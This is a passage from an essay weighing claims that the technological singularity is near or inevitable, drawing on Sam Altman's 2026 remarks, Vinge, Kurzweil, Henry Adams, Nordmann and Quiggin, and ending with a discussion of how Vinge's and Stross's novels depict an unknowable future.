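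By December, Altman was again placing the singularity in the future. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". Within five months, he had gone from saying we were "in" the singularity to saying we were "on the eve of" it, while AI kept improving. His claim therefore does not depend on any fixed measurement, though he may have meant a long period in July and its climax in December.

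Altman did mention numbers in December, when he looked forward to 100 or even 1,000 years of scientific progress in a single year, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新预言摊牌* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. He also described a graph he would like to draw, showing how many dollars' worth of computing people could usefully apply to one problem in each year since 2020. A top mathematician might not know how to use a million dollars' worth of chips on a single theorem, but a swarm of AI agents could use them. This quantity captures something that the price of computing misses. A company could measure it and publish the figures, although Altman did not say what value would mark the singularity.

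Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman also expects AI to push prices down so far that "GDP may go down" while people's lives get much better. If he means output in current dollars, real growth, which is adjusted for falling prices, could still pass 30% a year. If he means real output, his singularity could arrive without crossing any of the growth thresholds.

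Altman told the podcast that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He wants to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and predict what comes next. His December singularity is therefore close to Vinge's, which leaves open whether the change would be permanent. Altman does not think the limits need to last forever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

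### Calling it inevitable

Altman's call for limits makes sense only if people can still choose what happens. Other writers have presented the singularity as certain. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this claim to a 1983 article by Vinge. He thought that nobody could yet predict how the singularity would come about, but that this was "not important" because it was bound to come. In his 1993 paper, he added that the advantages of superhuman intelligence were so large that people would do whatever it took to get it before their competitors.

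Fisher and Severini call this position "strong transformationalism". They contrast it with the weaker view of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats a radical transformation as likely if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence is technically possible. The weaker view is easier to defend because one can examine each condition separately. Kurzweil holds the strong view. He extends his law back to the first atoms and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence, and calls the singularity humanity's destiny.

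A much older forecast shows the danger of treating a trend as a law. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the growth of coal production, which he reckoned had doubled every ten years in the nineteenth century. He later extended the law to human thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. At a doubling every ten years, coal output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1904 and 2024, but it grew roughly tenfold. Total energy use also grew far more slowly than his law required, so Adams could not defend it by arguing that other sources of power took over from coal, much as Kurzweil expects new kinds of computer to take over from old ones.

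Inevitability is also easy to confuse with irreversibility. Nobody can prevent an inevitable change, but it may still be easy to undo. For example, a river may flood every spring whatever the villagers do, but the water drains away by summer. An optional change can also be permanent, as when people build a dam that drowns a valley and wipes out a species that lived only there. Proving that advanced AI is bound to arrive therefore does not show that its effects will last.

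Predicting that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Fisher and Severini point out that if each company believes somebody will build superintelligence soon, each has a reason to hurry. Nordmann (2008) notes something similar about Moore's law in *Singular Simplicity*. The chip industry adopted the law as a plan and spent heavily to keep up with it, so it held partly because people decided to make it true. This is a good argument against treating the trend as a law of nature, but it does not show that the trend will stop, since companies may keep making the same decision.

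Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, mainly objects to careless extrapolation. His best example concerns devices that let people communicate with a computer through brain signals. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would match speech by 2020. If the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have reached about 180,000 letters a minute by then, enough for a short book. Nordmann thought the real limit was how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit.

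The forecast for 2020 was wrong, but progress did not stop. In 2023 two research teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Researchers avoided much of the difficulty by decoding the users' attempts to speak. Nordmann was right that the early growth rate could not continue, but a new method may overcome an obstacle that stopped an earlier one.

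Nordmann's argument that technology is not speeding up at all is less convincing. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, has seen mainly the growth of computing, along with the contraceptive pill. This comparison has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, which is that it depends on which inventions are chosen. Readers who commented on the article listed dozens of later ones. His stronger evidence is that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during his grandmother's lifetime. No later fall could be as large in absolute terms, because only a fifth of the original rate was left.

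### Arguing that nothing of the kind is near

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005. He reposted the review in October 2026, after a debate over Moll and Imas's growth forecasts reminded him of it (Quiggin 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed*). Quiggin accepted that computing was advancing at an unprecedented pace, but argued that progress outside that narrow sector had slowed to a crawl.

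His copy of the book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book by steamship. Air freight would have doubled the price. Yet he could download shelves of text within minutes for a few cents. He also noted that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly. These examples answer the question about quantity well, because they show that the pace of change looks very different in computing and in transport.

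Kurzweil's supporters would reply that sufficiently advanced technology makes the slow sectors irrelevant. Nobody needs to ship a book if a machine at home can assemble one from atoms. Quiggin found this unconvincing because atomic-scale manufacturing had produced much publicity but few products. That objection still holds more than twenty years later. But electronic books, which need no such machine, have made his wait for a book unnecessary, so a fast-moving technology can sometimes replace a slow one by simpler means.

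The new subtitle is harder to defend. It says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is "20 years away", referring to the old joke that fusion always stays the same distance in the future. The comparison does not fit Kurzweil, whose date for the singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and is now about 19. It also fits AI poorly, because during 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, as 凤凰网 recounts. Being superhuman at mathematics does not mean being superhuman at everything, but a twenty-year forecast should rest on newer evidence than a review from 2005. Quiggin's case about slow sectors does not depend on the subtitle, so he could be right about economic growth even if he is wrong about AI.

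### Writing about what nobody can foresee

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* emphasises that Vinge was a novelist as well as a computer scientist when he developed the idea of the singularity. In 1983 he complained that it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to write. He said a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between "so that the world remains intelligible". He found other ways round the problem.

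In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a small group of people skip the critical period in stasis, where time stops for them. They emerge to find the rest of humanity gone. The survivors argue about whether everyone died or became something greater, and Vinge never settles it. The singularity stays unknowable because no character experiences it. The novel also illustrates irreversible change, since the survivors are too few to rebuild the old world easily and do not know what ended it.

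Charles Stross took the opposite approach in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows one family through the whole transformation. Early in the novel, he compares the computing power of the world's newborn brains with that of its newly made chips, and notes that the chips will soon add more. He thus names a quantity to measure and a point at which one source overtakes the other, which is more than many non-fiction accounts offer. Later, uploaded copies of human minds travel between the stars in a probe the size of a drinks can. A reader commenting on Nordmann's article recalled the scene in which these copies sit in a simulated bar and debate whether the singularity has happened. One of them puts it in 1969, when the first data packets crossed the network that became the Internet, and the others disagree.
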